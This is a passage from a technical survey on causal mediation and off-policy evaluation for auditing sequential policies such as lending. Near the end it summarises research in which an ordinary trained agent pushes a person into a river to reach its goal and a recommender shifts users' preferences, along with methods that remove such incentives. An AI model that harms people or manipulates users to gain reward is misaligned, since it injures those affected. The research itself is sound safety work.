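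Wu and colleagues suggest that better test scores may not help without the traits that employers want. A failure of the proxy conditions could also produce such a reversal. The method assumes that suspensions are related to test scores only through the hidden traits, but a suspended student misses lessons, which may lower the student's scores directly.

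## Estimation from logged trajectories

After choosing an effect that can be determined from the records, an auditor must estimate it using data on a limited number of people. The records come from a logging policy, $\pi_b$, which is usually the lender's own rule. The audit also needs average outcomes under rules the lender never followed, such as refusing everyone. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term off-policy evaluation for estimating these averages from the logged records.

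### Plugging in, reweighting and combining

For the first lending decision, an auditor of group effects needs to know how group 1 would fare with group 0's mix of standings and decisions, and the true value is 0.548. The plug-in method estimates each factor in Pearl's mediation formula and substitutes the estimates into it. When standing and decision have only four combinations, the auditor can estimate the factors by counting logged cases. With a credit score and a dozen other variables, the auditor has to fit a model of outcomes, and any error in the model carries over into the estimate.

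Reweighting needs no outcome model. The auditor gives each member of group 1 the weight $w(m) = P(M=m \mid Z=0)/P(M=m \mid Z=1)$, so that the weighted group has group 0's distribution of $M$. For the lender, the weight is 1.5 for people who start in bad standing and 0.67 for people who start in good standing. The weighted average outcome is again 0.548, but this estimate depends on correct weights.

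A third method combines the two. If $\hat\mu_1(m)$ is the outcome that a model predicts for group 1, the estimate is

$$\underbrace{\text{average of } \hat\mu_1(M)}_{\text{over group 0}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } \hat w(M)\,\big(Y - \hat\mu_1(M)\big)}_{\text{over group 1}}.$$

Suppose the weights are correct but a poor model predicts 0.652 for everybody. The first term is 0.652 and the second is −0.104, so the estimate is 0.548, the correct value. If the model is right but the weights are all wrongly set to 1, the first term is 0.548 and the second is zero. The estimate is wrong only if both the model and the weights are wrong, in which case it is 0.652.

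When the analysis includes baseline covariates such as age, the auditor also needs a model of how group membership varies with them. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) introduced an estimator for this case. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) explains that this estimator approaches the right answer as the data grow if any two of the three models (outcome, mediator and group) are correct. Statisticians call such estimators multiply robust. The older practice of fitting one linear equation for the mediator and another for the outcome generally fails when the outcome equation is wrong.

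### The horizon problem

An auditor can evaluate a target policy $\pi$ that differs from the logging policy $\pi_b$ by reweighting whole trajectories. Each trajectory's weight is the product of $\pi(A_t \mid S_t)/\pi_b(A_t \mid S_t)$ over all its steps. Suppose the logging policy chose each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the target policy chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The one-step weights are 1.6 and 0.4. They average 1, but their mean square is $0.5 \times 1.6^2 + 0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 1.36$. If these probabilities are the same at every step, the mean squared weight after $T$ steps is $1.36^T$. Dividing the number of trajectories by the mean squared weight gives a rough effective sample size.

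| Steps | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 trajectories are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 7,353 |
| 5 | 4.65 | 2,150 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 462 |
| 20 | 469 | 21 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | less than 1 |

A sample can also understate the variance of the weights. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calculated the exact variance for an invented home-visiting programme. It rose from 2.8 after four decisions to 5.8 billion after 64. When Rawat estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated runs, the estimate for 64 decisions was lower than the one for 32, because the largest weights belong to trajectories so rare that none appeared in the runs.

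Even with only two decisions, estimates from logged data can be much less precise than those from an experiment. Suppose we use the lender's records to estimate how people would fare if it refused everyone twice. Each refusal gets a weight of 5 if the applicant is in good standing, because the lender refuses only a fifth of such people, and 1.25 if the applicant is in bad standing. To match the precision of an experiment that refused everyone twice, simple reweighting would need about 19 times as many applicants from group 0 and 32 times as many from group 1. Group 1 needs more because more of its members are in good standing, where refusals are rare.

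### Ratios of long-run states

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product by weighting single steps rather than whole trajectories. If the policy and the dynamics stay fixed, the share of people in each state usually settles down. Let $p^{\pi}(s)$ be this long-run share under $\pi$. The weight of a recorded step is then

$$\omega^{\pi}(S_t)\,\frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{\pi_b(A_t \mid S_t)}, \qquad \omega^{\pi}(s) = \frac{p^{\pi}(s)}{p^{\pi_b}(s)}.$$

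In group 0, 40.7 percent of people are in good standing in the long run under the lender's rule, and 33.3 percent would be if the lender never lent. The ratio $\omega$ is therefore 0.82 for good standing and 1.125 for bad standing. The mean squared weight of a step is 2.3 in group 0 and 2.8 in group 1, regardless of the length of the records.

Nobody has observed the long-run shares under a policy that nobody followed, but the auditor can work out the ratio from a balance condition. For every function $f$ of the state,

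$$E\left[\omega^{\pi}(S_t)\left\{f(S_t) - \frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{\pi_b(A_t \mid S_t)}\, f(S_{t+1})\right\}\right] = 0.$$

If $f$ is 1 for good standing and 0 for bad, the condition means that the weighted share of people in good standing equals the weighted share who arrive in it. Without lending, group 0's arrivals are $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 = \tfrac{1}{3}$, which matches the group's share in good standing. With two states, this equation and the requirement that $\omega$ averages 1 determine the ratio. If the state is continuous, the auditor can check the condition for only a limited class of functions, so a ratio that passes may still be wrong.

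The method assumes that the dynamics are the same at every step, that the recorded state is complete, and that the logged process has settled. It estimates long-run averages, not the outcome of a particular decision. Rawat describes a variant with a separate ratio for each step, which does not assume stationarity but needs many people at every step. In the home-visiting simulation with 500 trajectories and 64 decisions, this variant's typical error was 13 percent of the true value, compared with 285 percent for full trajectory weights. A plug-in estimate was off by only 3 percent, but its model of the programme was correct by design.

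Reweighting cannot make up for states missing from the log. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) warns that short records may not cover the states a policy would eventually produce. An auditor can reduce this problem by estimating the effect of a smaller policy change. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) estimates how long-run welfare would respond to a slight shift in the existing policy. It finds that simple estimators of this response remain stable as the horizon grows and do not require a record of every state variable. For the lender, this would show the effect of approving slightly more people, but not the effect of all its past lending.

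Some of the three runs of a policy audit are therefore much harder to estimate than others. If the records come from the lender's own rule, the average under $\pi$ is the recorded average. The hybrid run changes only the last decision, so it needs a weight for one action. Only the run under $\pi_0$ needs trajectory weights or state ratios. The effect of the latest decision is thus fairly easy to estimate, but the state-carried effect is subject to the full horizon problem.

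### A four-way split of a policy's effect

Ge and colleagues presented estimators for long-run effects of this kind at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. Their model adds a mediator $M_t$, which the action affects and which in turn affects both the reward and the next state. In their main example, the action is a phone notification, the mediators are the recipient's step count and hours of sleep, and the reward is a mood score.

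They compare five runs, of which the third is the hybrid run.

| Run | Actions before step $t$ | Mediators before step $t$ | Action at $t$ | Mediator at $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\pi$ | as under $\pi$ | $\pi$ | as under $\pi$ |
| 2 | $\pi$ | as under $\pi$ | $\pi_0$ | as under $\pi$ |
| 3 | $\pi$ | as under $\pi$ | $\pi_0$ | as under $\pi_0$ |
| 4 | $\pi_0$ | as under $\pi$ | $\pi_0$ | as under $\pi_0$ |
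| 5 | $\pi_0$ | as under $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ | as under $\pi_0$ |

Subtracting each run's average reward from that of the run above gives, in order, the immediate direct, immediate mediated, delayed direct and delayed mediated effects, which add up to the total effect. Both delayed effects pass through $S_t$, so their sum is the state-carried policy effect. The delayed direct effect is direct only in that it bypasses the earlier mediators.

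For example, suppose half of a loan's benefit comes from letting the borrower clear an expensive overdraft, and the overdraft is the mediator. At the lender's second decision, the policy's total effect of 0.062 in group 0 would split into 0.022 for each immediate effect and 0.009 for each delayed effect.

The fourth run raises the recanting witness problem, because earlier states influence both later mediators and later rewards. Ge and colleagues therefore draw the earlier mediators at random given the person's history, as Zheng and van der Laan do. The division of the delayed effect into direct and mediated parts is interventional, but the total delayed effect does not depend on the random draw. Their main split also measures the direct effect with the mediator at its value under $\pi$, which reverses the order in our definitions of the NDE and NIE. An appendix gives the split in our order.

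### Estimators with some protection against error

For a policy $\pi$, let $\eta$ be the long-run average reward and $Q(s,a)$ the total by which future rewards are expected to exceed that average after action $a$ in state $s$. The direct method estimates both from the Bellman equation, which links the value of one state to the reward received and the value of the next. Ge and colleagues then add a correction to the direct estimate $\eta_d$:

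$$\eta_d + \text{average of } \omega^{\pi}(S_t)\,\frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{\pi_b(A_t \mid S_t)}\Big[R_t + Q(S_{t+1},\pi) - Q(S_t,A_t) - \eta_d\Big],$$

where $Q(S_{t+1},\pi)$ is averaged over the actions $\pi$ would take. If $\eta_d$ and $Q$ are right, the bracket averages zero and the correction disappears. If the weights are right instead, the balance condition makes the two $Q$ terms cancel, the two $\eta_d$ terms cancel as well, and the weighted average reward remains.

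The same construction protects the estimates of the four effects unequally against incorrect models. The estimators of the immediate effects work if any one of three sets of models is correct. Two of these sets contain the state ratio and the logging policy, plus either the reward model or the mediator model. The third contains the value functions, average rewards, reward model and mediator model. The delayed effects have only two such sets, and both include the mediator model. An auditor who wants only the total state-carried effect does not need a correct mediator model, because correct state ratios and logging probabilities are enough for both runs compared in that effect.

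Ge and colleagues ran simulations with two-valued states, actions, mediators and rewards, and their estimators behaved as the theory predicts when some of the models were deliberately misspecified. They also tested single-stage estimators, which are designed for one decision. Every estimator gave correct immediate effects when each state was an independent draw. When actions moved people between states, only the single-stage estimators were biased, because they average over the states in the log instead of those the policy would produce. If our log came from a lottery that approved half of all applicants, they would put the immediate benefit of the lender's rule in group 1 at 0.120 instead of its long-run value of 0.125, and they would miss the delayed effect entirely.

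A more realistic simulation used continuous states, mediators and rewards. The direct and weighting estimators of the delayed effects remained biased as the data grew, while the combined estimators became more accurate.

This kind of robustness protects against bias but does not ensure precision. In one of Rawat's tests, with 500 trajectories and 16 decisions, a combined estimator with a correct outcome model but wrong action probabilities had no detectable bias. Its typical error was 6.4, however, compared with 0.8 when both were correct. A plug-in estimate from a wrong model was biased by 0.38, but its typical error was only 0.41. An auditor should therefore check the spread of the weights before choosing the combined estimator.

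### The Intern Health Study

Ge and colleagues applied their estimators to a six-month study of 1,565 medical interns. Each day, with probability 0.75, an app sent a notification such as a reminder to take a break or a summary of recent sleep. They compared this policy with sending nothing and used the previous mood score as the state.

| Effect on mood | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
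| Immediate direct | −0.007 | 0.007 |
| Immediate mediated | −0.000 | 0.001 |
| Delayed direct | −0.085 | 0.034 |
| Delayed mediated | −0.008 | 0.004 |
| Total | −0.100 | 0.041 |

The notifications appear to have lowered interns' mood slightly, and 93 percent of the estimated effect passed through their previous mood. A test of immediate effects alone would have shown almost no effect. An earlier analysis of the study found that notifications lowered mood when interns were already in good spirits, which was the case in most of the records.

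Randomizing the notifications protects these estimates from hidden influences on who received one, but it does not guarantee that yesterday's mood captures everything the notifications changed. Interns received a notification on three days out of four on average, so an intern would go a whole week without one about once in 16,000 weeks. The study covered about 41,000 intern-weeks and should contain only two or three such weeks. The estimate for a policy of sending nothing therefore combines the effects of single days. If irritation with the app accumulates over a month, a state made up of one mood score would miss it.

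Ge and colleagues also evaluated a rule that sends notifications depending on mood. Its estimated total effect was +0.090 (standard error 0.037), of which the delayed direct effect made up 0.077. They derived the rule from the study's data, and a rule tends to look better on the data used to choose it.

The study did not compare groups. An auditor could extend it by estimating the four effects separately for two groups, such as men and women, and subtracting, but the standard error would be a serious obstacle. If each group contained half of the interns and the data were equally noisy in both, the standard error of the difference in delayed direct effects would be about 0.068, twice the published figure. The difference would have to be about 0.136, more than the whole effect, to reach two standard errors. If one group made up a tenth of the interns, the standard error would be 0.113.

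### Later methods for long records

*Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to several mediators that influence one another, such as activity, sleep and heart rate variability, and illustrates it on the same study. The model is linear and assumes that treatment does not depend on a person's history, which is reasonable for notifications sent at random but not for loan decisions based on credit standing. The dynamics can change over a fixed number of steps but must be constant over an infinite horizon, since otherwise the analyst would have to guess how the system behaves after the records end.

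Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, targets a different effect, called an excursion effect, that suits long records. It is the effect on a final outcome of changing the treatment at one time point while leaving the logging policy in place at all others. For our lender, approving rather than refusing everyone in the first round, then applying the usual rule in the second, would raise the final share in good standing by 0.046 in group 0 and 0.104 in group 1. Because only one decision departs from the logging policy, the estimator does not multiply weights over the horizon.

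Qian then splits the excursion effect into a part that passes through the mediator recorded immediately after the treatment and a part that does not. The two parts are natural effects and add up to the total, though the "direct" part includes any effect that passes through later mediators. When the treatment probabilities are known, the estimators are doubly robust. Qian applied them to HeartSteps, a trial that randomised activity suggestions five times a day for 42 days. The part of the effect on long-term activity that passed through the next half hour's steps became relatively more important as the trial went on. An auditor could estimate excursion effects for each group, but these effects would not add up to the effect of replacing the whole policy.

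### What comparing groups adds

A large log can still contain very few of the observations needed to estimate the direct effect. Suppose the lender refused nearly everyone in group 1 who was in bad standing, so that only 0.5 percent of the group were in bad standing with a loan, compared with 12 percent of group 0. With 1,000 members of group 1 in the log, the estimate of how that 12 percent of group 0 would fare under group 1's dynamics would use only five people. Their outcomes alone would contribute a standard error of about 0.027 to the estimated direct effect.

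Fitting one model to both groups makes such estimates less variable, but the model's assumptions may rule out the difference the auditor is looking for. A model with no interaction between group and approval, for example, cannot represent a loan being worth more to group 1. Methods that shrink uncertain estimates towards an overall average have a similar but less severe problem, because they pull the smaller group's estimates towards the larger group's. An auditor can restrict the comparison to states that both groups often reach, but this changes the effect being estimated, so the description of the effect should include the restriction.

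Missing repayments also affect the groups unequally. Valdrighi and colleagues give the extreme example of a common criterion that compares approval rates among people who would repay. If these rates are calculated only from approved applicants, both are 100 percent, so the gap is always zero.

To judge a prediction model's errors among refused applicants, Valdrighi and colleagues reweight people whom some version of the policy approved. For our lender in group 0, the weights would be 3.14 for bad standing and 0.20 for good. This raises the share in bad standing from 27 percent, as among approved applicants, to 86 percent, as among refused ones. The method fails if the lender never approves anyone in bad standing, or if it secretly considers savings. They also derive a guarantee for gaps in repayment ability. The true gap is at most 4 points if the measured gap and the bias from predicted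 repayments are each at most 2.

Changes over time can bias the comparison even when each group's records look stable. Group 0 starts less than one percentage point below its long-run share in good standing, while group 1 starts almost 11 points below its own. A method that assumes the early records already reflect these long-run shares would be nearly right for group 0 but wrong for group 1, which would bias the estimated difference between them. If group 1's job-market advantage also fell from 0.1 to zero halfway through the log, a model fitted to the pooled records would give an estimate of about 0.05, which is wrong for both periods. Estimating the effects separately for early and late records would reveal the change, but each estimate would be based on even fewer people.

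### How much hidden confounding would change the answer

No estimator corrects for a common cause that the records omit. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a cause would have to be to change the conclusion. As in the earlier example of unrecorded savings, the error in the direct effect equals the benefit of savings times the difference in how common they are between the groups. To explain all of the lender's 0.144, savings that added 0.3 would have to be 48 percentage points more common in group 1 among people with the same standing and decision. An auditor can ask people who know the town whether that is plausible.

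A policy audit needs to consider whether the confounding differs between groups. The state-carried difference of 0.027 at the second decision depends on estimates that a loan is worth 0.1 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. If hidden savings had inflated both estimates by 0.1, loans would do nothing for group 0, but the difference would fall only to 0.022. If they had inflated only group 1's estimate, by 0.12, the difference would vanish. Similar confounding in both groups largely cancels here, so the auditor should focus on why lenders might use unrecorded information differently for each group.

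Imai and colleagues' version of sensitivity analysis varies the correlation between the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of a learned teaching policy, also reports how its results would change under unmeasured confounding. The policy increased practice attempts by about 77, and the estimated indirect effect on scores was 0.162 through attempts and 0.232 through practice time. The two indirect effects should not be added, because they come from separate analyses of overlapping behaviour. Motivation could confound both estimates, since more motivated students may both practise more and score higher.

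Other data can sometimes remove the confounding. Rawat describes using an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by shifting the decision. One example uses travel time to a specialist hospital as the instrument in a study of newborns' admission to intensive care. Random assignment of loan applicants to strict or lenient officers would be a similar instrument, as long as the officers affected borrowers only through their decisions. In Rawat's simulation of retail pricing, an instrument removed most of the bias but made the estimates noisier.

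### Choosing which data to collect

An auditor who can still collect data should focus on the combinations of cause and mediator that limit precision. In *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) study how to do this when the goal is to find which of several treatments $x$ has the highest $E[Y(x,M(x_0))]$, the average outcome when the mediator keeps its value under a baseline treatment $x_0$. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates which treatments are hardest to tell apart and samples those more, while continuing to sample every relevant combination of treatment and mediator value.

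They tested it on records of 3.16 million online adverts, with ten adverts as the treatments, the visibility of the advert's position as the mediator and a click as the outcome. The advert with the highest click rate had appeared in the top position 23.7 percent of the time. A different advert, which had appeared there 9.9 percent of the time, performed best when position was held at its baseline distribution.

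| Sampling method | Median samples needed | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Targets combinations of advert and position | 12,928 | 4,864 to 33,984 |
| Targets adverts only | 25,856 | 11,520 to 38,848 |
| Estimates the baseline first | 18,304 | 8,960 to 38,016 |
| Samples adverts equally | 21,248 | 9,472 to 38,016 |

The ranges overlap a lot, so the saving in any one run is uncertain. In further experiments, the advantage was largest when some combinations were rare. The method also assumes cross-world independence.

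An auditor can often choose whose outcomes to follow up, even though nobody can assign people to social groups. Suppose the bank's files already show everyone's standing and decision, but tracing outcomes is expensive. To estimate how group 1 would fare with group 0's mix of standings and decisions, the auditor should trace more members of group 1 whose combination of standing and decision is common in group 0 and has variable outcomes. In the original lending example, this would need about a quarter fewer people than tracing members of group 1 at random, for the same precision. If only 0.5 percent of group 1 were in bad standing and received a loan, it would need about a fifth as many people as random tracing.

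## Estimation in a simulator

Logged records show each borrower in one group and under one policy. A simulator can rerun the same borrower with the group changed and the random draws unchanged, so it can produce the nested counterfactual $Y(1,M(0))$ for each simulated person. How well the result applies to real people depends on whether the simulator's probabilities match the real ones and, for some effects, on how the code uses its random numbers.

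### Running the same person again

To estimate the effects of group membership, the auditor repeats these steps for many simulated people:

1. Draw all the noise terms for one person.
2. Run the process with $Z=0$, and store the mediator $M(0)$ and the outcome $Y(0)$.
3. Run it again with the same noise and $Z=1$, but overwrite the mediator with the stored $M(0)$. The outcome is $Y(1,M(0))$.
4. Run it once more with the same noise and $Z=1$, overwriting nothing. The outcome is $Y(1)$.

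The average of $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0)$ is the natural direct effect, and the average of $Y(1) - Y(1,M(0))$ is the natural indirect effect.

For the lender's first decision, each borrower needs three random numbers, one each for starting standing, the decision and the next standing. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25. In group 0, the borrower starts in bad standing (0.5 is above 0.4), the lender refuses the loan (0.3 is above 0.2), and the borrower stays in bad standing (0.25 is above 0.2). With group 1's dynamics but the same bad standing and refusal, the threshold for good standing rises to 0.3, so the borrower reaches it. The unrestricted run in group 1 also ends in good standing. This borrower therefore adds 1 to the direct effect and 0 to the indirect effect. Over many borrowers, the three averages approach the values calculated earlier, 0.404, 0.548 and 0.652.

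A policy audit is simpler, because the auditor only has to run $\pi$, the hybrid and $\pi_0$ in each group and never overwrites anything.

### Sharing random numbers

Using the same noise in every run makes the estimates more precise. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the outcomes in two runs, the variance of their average difference over $n$ simulated people is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(Y') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Y')\big).$$

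The covariance is zero for independent runs and usually positive for runs that share noise. Estimating the lender's direct effect with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 4,900 simulated borrowers with shared noise and 19,500 without. Sharing noise reduces the required sample more when the effect is small. For the state-carried difference of 0.027, a simulator with shared noise needs about 325 people per run from each group, compared with about 5,000 in the experiment described earlier.

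*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) measured such savings in disease models. In a model of a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth, properly matched random numbers reduced the number of simulations needed to estimate the deaths prevented by a factor of 38 when the programme reached 10 percent of women, and by a factor of 3 when it reached 90 percent. In a model of HIV prevention, the reduction for estimating infections averted fell from 24-fold after 5 years to 1.4-fold after 50, as the programme came to affect most of the simulated population.

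Starting both runs from the same seed is often not enough to match the numbers. A seed fixes a list of random numbers, and most code takes the next one on the list for each random event. Suppose the lender's simulator also draws a loan size for each approved applicant. If changing the first applicant's group turns a refusal into an approval, the code takes an extra number for the loan size, and every later random event gets a different number. Klein and colleagues found that such mismatches made the HIV programme appear to cause infections in many pairs of runs. With matched numbers, this happened in very few pairs.

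Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, point out that averages within each ordinary scenario remain correct despite the mismatch, but comparisons of individuals across scenarios fail. They warn that this can contaminate mediation estimates. In the lending example, suppose that when the code overwrites the mediator, it skips the two draws that would have produced the starting standing and the decision. The number that determined a borrower's starting standing in the group 0 run then determines their next standing in the nested run. Everyone who started in good standing has a low number, so they all end in good standing too. The nested average is then 0.42 instead of 0.548, which makes the direct effect 0.016 instead of 0.144 and the indirect effect 0.232 instead of 0.104. Extra runs would not fix the error, and checking the ordinary averages for the two groups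 would not reveal it, because they would still be correct.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "borrower 17, next standing, year 2", so that extra draws elsewhere don't change it. They also suggest adding draws that should have no effect and checking whether any outcome changes. A change reveals a mismatch, but the numbers may still be mismatched if no outcome changes.

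Choosing the labels is a modelling decision. In Buffalo and colleagues' example, a patient has an appointment with one healthcare worker in one scenario and a different worker in the other. The modeller can attach the chance of infection to the appointment, which gives both scenarios the same random number, or to the pair of people, which gives each scenario its own. An auditor faces the same choice if a borrower would have dealt with a different loan officer had they belonged to the other group.

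### Averages and individuals

For many effects, these choices affect only the estimate's precision. If the mediator is the pair $(S_t, A_t)$ and the noise terms are independent, the mediation formula gives the average of $Y(1,M(0))$ from the simulator's probabilities alone. An auditor who drew a new random number for the last transition would still get 0.548, but with larger variance. Likewise, the averages in a policy audit do not depend on how the runs share their noise.

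The effect for one recorded person does depend on how the code draws the next standing. Take a borrower in group 0 who was in bad standing, was refused a loan and stayed in bad standing. We want the probability that this borrower would have reached good standing under group 1's dynamics, with the same starting standing and refusal. The chance of reaching good standing is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, but these two numbers alone don't determine that probability.

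| How the code draws the next standing | Probability for this borrower |
|---|---|
| The same number $U$ in both groups | 12.5% |
| A separate number for each group | 30% |
| $U$ in group 0 and $1-U$ in group 1 | 37.5% |

In the first row, we know from the record that $U$ is above 0.2, and the borrower would have reached good standing if $U$ is at most 0.3, so the probability that they would have reached it is $0.1/0.8$. All three versions produce the same probabilities within each group and give an average direct effect of 0.1 for people with this standing and decision. No records or experiments could show which version is right for this borrower.

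If there is a recanting witness, even the averages depend on the code, so different simulators of the earlier two-state example could return any of its three answers.

### Explaining one failed treatment

Reviewing a single case requires individual effects of this kind. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) study how one action changed the outcome of a recorded trajectory when several decision-makers acted afterwards. They split the action's effect into a part that passes through everyone's later actions and a part that passes through the state transitions.

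Let $a^*$ be the action actually taken, $a$ the alternative, and $B(a)$ all the later actions that would have followed $a$. If $Y$ is the recorded outcome and $\tau$ the recorded trajectory, the two parts are

$$\text{through later actions} = E[Y(a^*, B(a)) \mid \tau] - Y,$$
$$\text{through state transitions} = E[Y(a) \mid \tau] - E[Y(a^*, B(a)) \mid \tau].$$

The two parts add up to the total effect, $E[Y(a) \mid \tau] - Y$. We reversed the sign of the state term, which the paper subtracts. The split holds the original action fixed while changing the later actions, which is Pearl's order for the indirect effect and the opposite of ours. If both parts were measured from the original trajectory, they would not generally add up to the total effect, as Triantafyllou and colleagues confirmed in a simulated delivery task.

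The simulation works like the one for group effects, except that it first draws noise only from values that reproduce the recorded trajectory. The program then runs the alternative action, stores the actions that follow, and imposes them in a rerun that keeps the original action.

Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician can override it. The treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician had followed a recommendation to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the estimated chance of success would have been 82 percent. Of this 0.82 effect, 0.374 passes through the later actions of the clinician and the AI system, and 0.446 through the state transitions. Later treatment decisions respond to the patient's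 condition, so both parts depend on the state. Neither corresponds to the state-carried policy effect defined earlier.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the 0.374 between the two decision-makers. A single-agent effect is the change in outcome when only one acts as they would have after the alternative action, while the other repeats the recorded actions. These effects need not add up to the joint effect, because a better recommendation may help only if the clinician also stops overriding it. From 600 failed treatments, they selected 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The sum of the two single-agent effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95 percent.

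Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint effect among agents. With two agents, each agent's share is the average of what it adds when it changes first and what it adds when it changes second, so the shares always sum to the joint effect. In the sepsis example, the AI system's share is larger than the clinician's. They suggest that if the clinician could not have predicted how the AI system would respond, the clinician should bear 73.5 percent of the blame for the action rather than all of it.

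They also divide up the part of the effect that passes through state transitions, giving each later state a share based on how much knowing the noise at that step would reduce the uncertainty about that part. Almost all of it goes to the patient's state at step 13. These shares show where the estimate is uncertain, so they do not identify the state that did the most harm.

### The assumption behind the sepsis figures

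Each of these figures requires an assumption about how noise carries over between worlds. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that effects through chosen agents are not identifiable when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, because the next state is a recanting witness.

They solve this by assuming noise monotonicity. For each variable, we put the possible values in order and assume that a larger noise term never produces a lower value, whatever values the variable's direct causes take. This determines every counterfactual and rules out the version of the lending code that used $U$ in one group and $1-U$ in the other. Any set of transition probabilities and policies can satisfy the assumption, so no data could refute it.

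The order of the values makes no difference when standing is only good or bad, but it can matter a great deal when there are three or more values. Suppose that a borrower can have no loan, be repaying one or be in arrears, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in group 1. If we order the values as no loan, repaying, arrears, everyone in arrears in group 0 would also be in arrears in group 1. If we order them as no loan, arrears, repaying, everyone in arrears in group 0 would be repaying in group 1.

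In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues tested wrong orders in a simulated navigation task where they knew the correct one. Some wrong orders produced large errors, but reversing the correct order produced relatively small ones. In the later paper, they repeated the sepsis analysis with five other randomly chosen orders and found similar average patterns. This supports their conclusions about averages, but individual figures such as 0.374 could still change considerably with the order.

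The patients and the clinician in both papers are simulated, and the researchers set the clinician's trust in the AI system as a parameter. Neither paper compares social groups. An auditor could calculate the same split for patients in two groups, but the result would still depend on the assumed order, even after averaging over patients.

### Training an agent on part of its return

Nested counterfactuals can also serve as a training objective. At an AAAI conference in February 2022, Farquhar and colleagues presented path-specific objectives, which reward an agent only for the part of its return that does not pass through a "delicate" part of the state. They call a part of the state, such as users' preferences, delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it.

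If $M$ is the delicate state, $G$ the return, $a$ a possible action and $\bar a$ a default action, the agent chooses $a$ to maximise $E[G(a, M(\bar a))]$. The delicate state takes the values it would have had under the default, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to fill in these values:

- A policy baseline simulates a trusted policy and uses the delicate states it produces. This is the most principled method, but it needs a good simulator of the whole system.
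- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change.
- A fixed state keeps the delicate state at its current value, which is reasonable if it changes little.

The values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

In a small demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained with the person's position fixed takes the long route, because the short one is always blocked in its training objective. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short route.

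The larger experiment used a simulated recommender with 10 user types and 10 article types. The system earned a reward for each click, and users who clicked visited more often. Users also became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty. All three methods slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, while loyalty changed about as fast as before. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations, did slightly better than the others.

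Some drift remained, and even a completely random policy shifted preferences, because in this simulator users grow more interested in anything they see. A policy can therefore influence a state even when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues say their method gives safe results only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to be harmful, and they call proving stability an open problem. Similarly, a bank's loans change its borrowers' credit standing even if the bank gains nothing from the change, and the state-carried policy effect includes that change.

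A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), defines incentives for influence more broadly, to include accidental side effects of pursuing the objective. *MONA* (2025) removes incentives with a different training method, in which the agent optimises only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. It proves that such an agent has no incentive to control states beyond the one its action immediately produces, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all later states. Neither result shows that the agent leaves later states unchanged.

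### When the simulator is wrong

Deng and colleagues set the dynamics in the Allocation experiments, so they knew whether those dynamics were fair. An auditor usually has to learn the dynamics from records, and how the auditor pools those records can determine the result.

Suppose an auditor pools equally large samples from the two lending groups and estimates the chance of good standing from current standing and the decision alone. The simulator then applies the same dynamics to everyone, and a loan raises that chance by 0.14 for people in bad standing and by 0.16 for people in good standing.

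| | Actual | Pooled simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Good standing after one decision, group 0 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Good standing after one decision, group 1 | 0.652 | 0.580 |
| Good standing after one decision, both groups | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Direct effect of group | 0.144 | 0 |
| Indirect effect of group | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Extra benefit to group 1 from first-round loans | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| Gap in the long run | 0.301 | 0 |

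The simulator reproduces the overall share in good standing exactly, and its indirect effect matches by coincidence. But it has no direct effect, understates how much more group 1 gains from lending, and predicts that the gap will eventually disappear.

Including group in the model does not always solve the problem, because pooling records from different years can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose both groups have the same dynamics, but good standing is 10 percentage points more likely for everyone in boom years. If 70 percent of group 1's records and 30 percent of group 0's come from boom years, a simulator that ignores the year will give group 1 a false advantage of 4 percentage points among people with the same standing and decision, as unrecorded savings did earlier.

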